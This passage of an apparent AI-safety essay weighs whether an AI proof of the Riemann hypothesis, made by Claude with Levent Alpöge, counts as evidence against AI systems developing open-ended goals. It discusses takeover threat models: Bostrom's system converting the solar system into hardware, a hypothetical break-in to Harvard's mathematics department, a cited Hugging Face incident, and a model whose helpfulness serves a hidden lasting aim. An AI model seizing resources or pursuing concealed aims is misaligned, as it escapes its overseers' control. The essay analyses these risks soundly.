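Others had expected an AI capable of this to be dangerous. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland said in 2024 that such a system "is not one I'd want to meet" (quoted in Häggström 2026, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*). In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an AI that is given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis and converts the solar system into computing hardware to do it (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). According to LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, the idea may have come from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research.

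Bostrom's example shows why a goal with a clear end may not be enough to make a system safe. A proof would complete the task, but until the system finds one, more computing power might always help. Alpöge's success does not refute the scenario, which concerns a system powerful enough to take over the solar system.

The system that found the proof was very different from a poker program. Häggström describes it as an unreleased Anthropic model that Alpöge prompted patiently. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine report that the proof took Alpöge months of repeated, expert-guided work, whereas most of OpenAI's mathematical results from October came from a single prompt.

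In a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge gives Claude much of the credit. Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches that already worked together in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to the right counterpart of that setting. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

Anthropic reports that in an earlier, unsuccessful attempt to answer the question, Claude also found a new result as a by-product, offered to write a paper about it, and recommended that a human number theorist check the work. Pluribus could not have taken even modest initiatives like these.

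The task had more in common with poker. Its rules were exact, and success was clearly defined, since Lean either accepts a proof of the stated theorem or rejects it. The proof checker partly served as a simulator, because a wrong step wasted computing time but did no other damage. However, later steps built on earlier ones, and Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, so the work did not come in short, independent pieces.

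Ngo's guess has held up so far. A general system helped solve the problem, and none of these accounts describes it trying to seize resources or harm anyone. This suggests that a system can do superhuman work on an isolated problem without obvious trouble even if it is less narrow than Libratus. But Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, and outsiders have not seen everything the model did.

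Snider draws the stronger conclusion that Claude combines superhuman research ability with a lack of "broad desires to do things in the real world", partly because the project produced no security incident. If Claude had tried to break into Harvard's mathematics department to look for a solution, Snider expects that the procedures that followed the Hugging Face incident would have stopped it. A commenter replies that ordinary alignment methods may fail the first time a superintelligent system has a strong reason to get around them.

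Models with very different goals could also have caused no incident. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* describes a model that gets someone to a meeting next Thursday in one conversation and investigates a scientific question in another, with no lasting aim connecting the two. Claude may have worked on the hypothesis in this way, only because Alpöge asked. But a model with a lasting aim of its own might have produced the same proof if being helpful served that aim.

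The proof also does not show that the model would be safe at tasks further down Ngo's list. Mowshowitz quotes a comment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Williams mentions the opposite possibility, that the ability needed for the proof does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Even then, the model might be useful for AI research, which involves a lot of both. Pluribus posed no such risk because nobody could give it another task.

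Ngo also compares the order in which humans and AI might reach different abilities. Humans came to dominate the planet without proving the Riemann hypothesis, because evolution directed their intelligence more towards building civilisations than towards mathematics. Ngo hopes that AI systems will be much better at science than at taking over the world. AI has now proved the hypothesis without taking over the world, which fits that hope. The Hugging Face incident is a reason for caution, because breaking into a company's computers is more useful for seizing power than number theory is.

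### Possibility and likelihood

Libratus is a counterexample to the claim that every system with superhuman strategic skill must have open-ended goals. But we can't infer from this one program how often other systems will have such goals.

Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, makes the difference clear. Let H be the claim that highly capable general systems usually develop open-ended goals, and let E be the fact that the poker programs had none. Then

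odds of H after learning E = odds of H before × (probability of E if H is true) / (probability of E if H is false)

Someone who believes H would still expect a poker program to have no such goals, because it is not a general system, and someone who rejects H would expect the same. Both probabilities are close to 1, so their ratio is too, and learning about Libratus should hardly change anyone's opinion of H. The same is true of more poker programs and the later Stratego programs.

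The Riemann proof is somewhat better evidence, because it involved a general system. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with open-ended goals would have had a one in five chance of visibly misbehaving during the project, and a model without them would have had almost no chance. The fraction is then 0.8, and someone who began by giving H a 50% chance should lower it to about 44%. The change is small because a model with such goals would most likely have behaved well too.

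So the poker programs are good evidence that other highly capable systems could lack open-ended goals when their tasks resemble poker. They do not show that this is possible for a system that can run a company or cure cancer, because no one has shown that a system without such goals could do that work. Better evidence would come from general systems working on long real-world projects, where money or computing power would help and the system had a real opportunity to acquire it.
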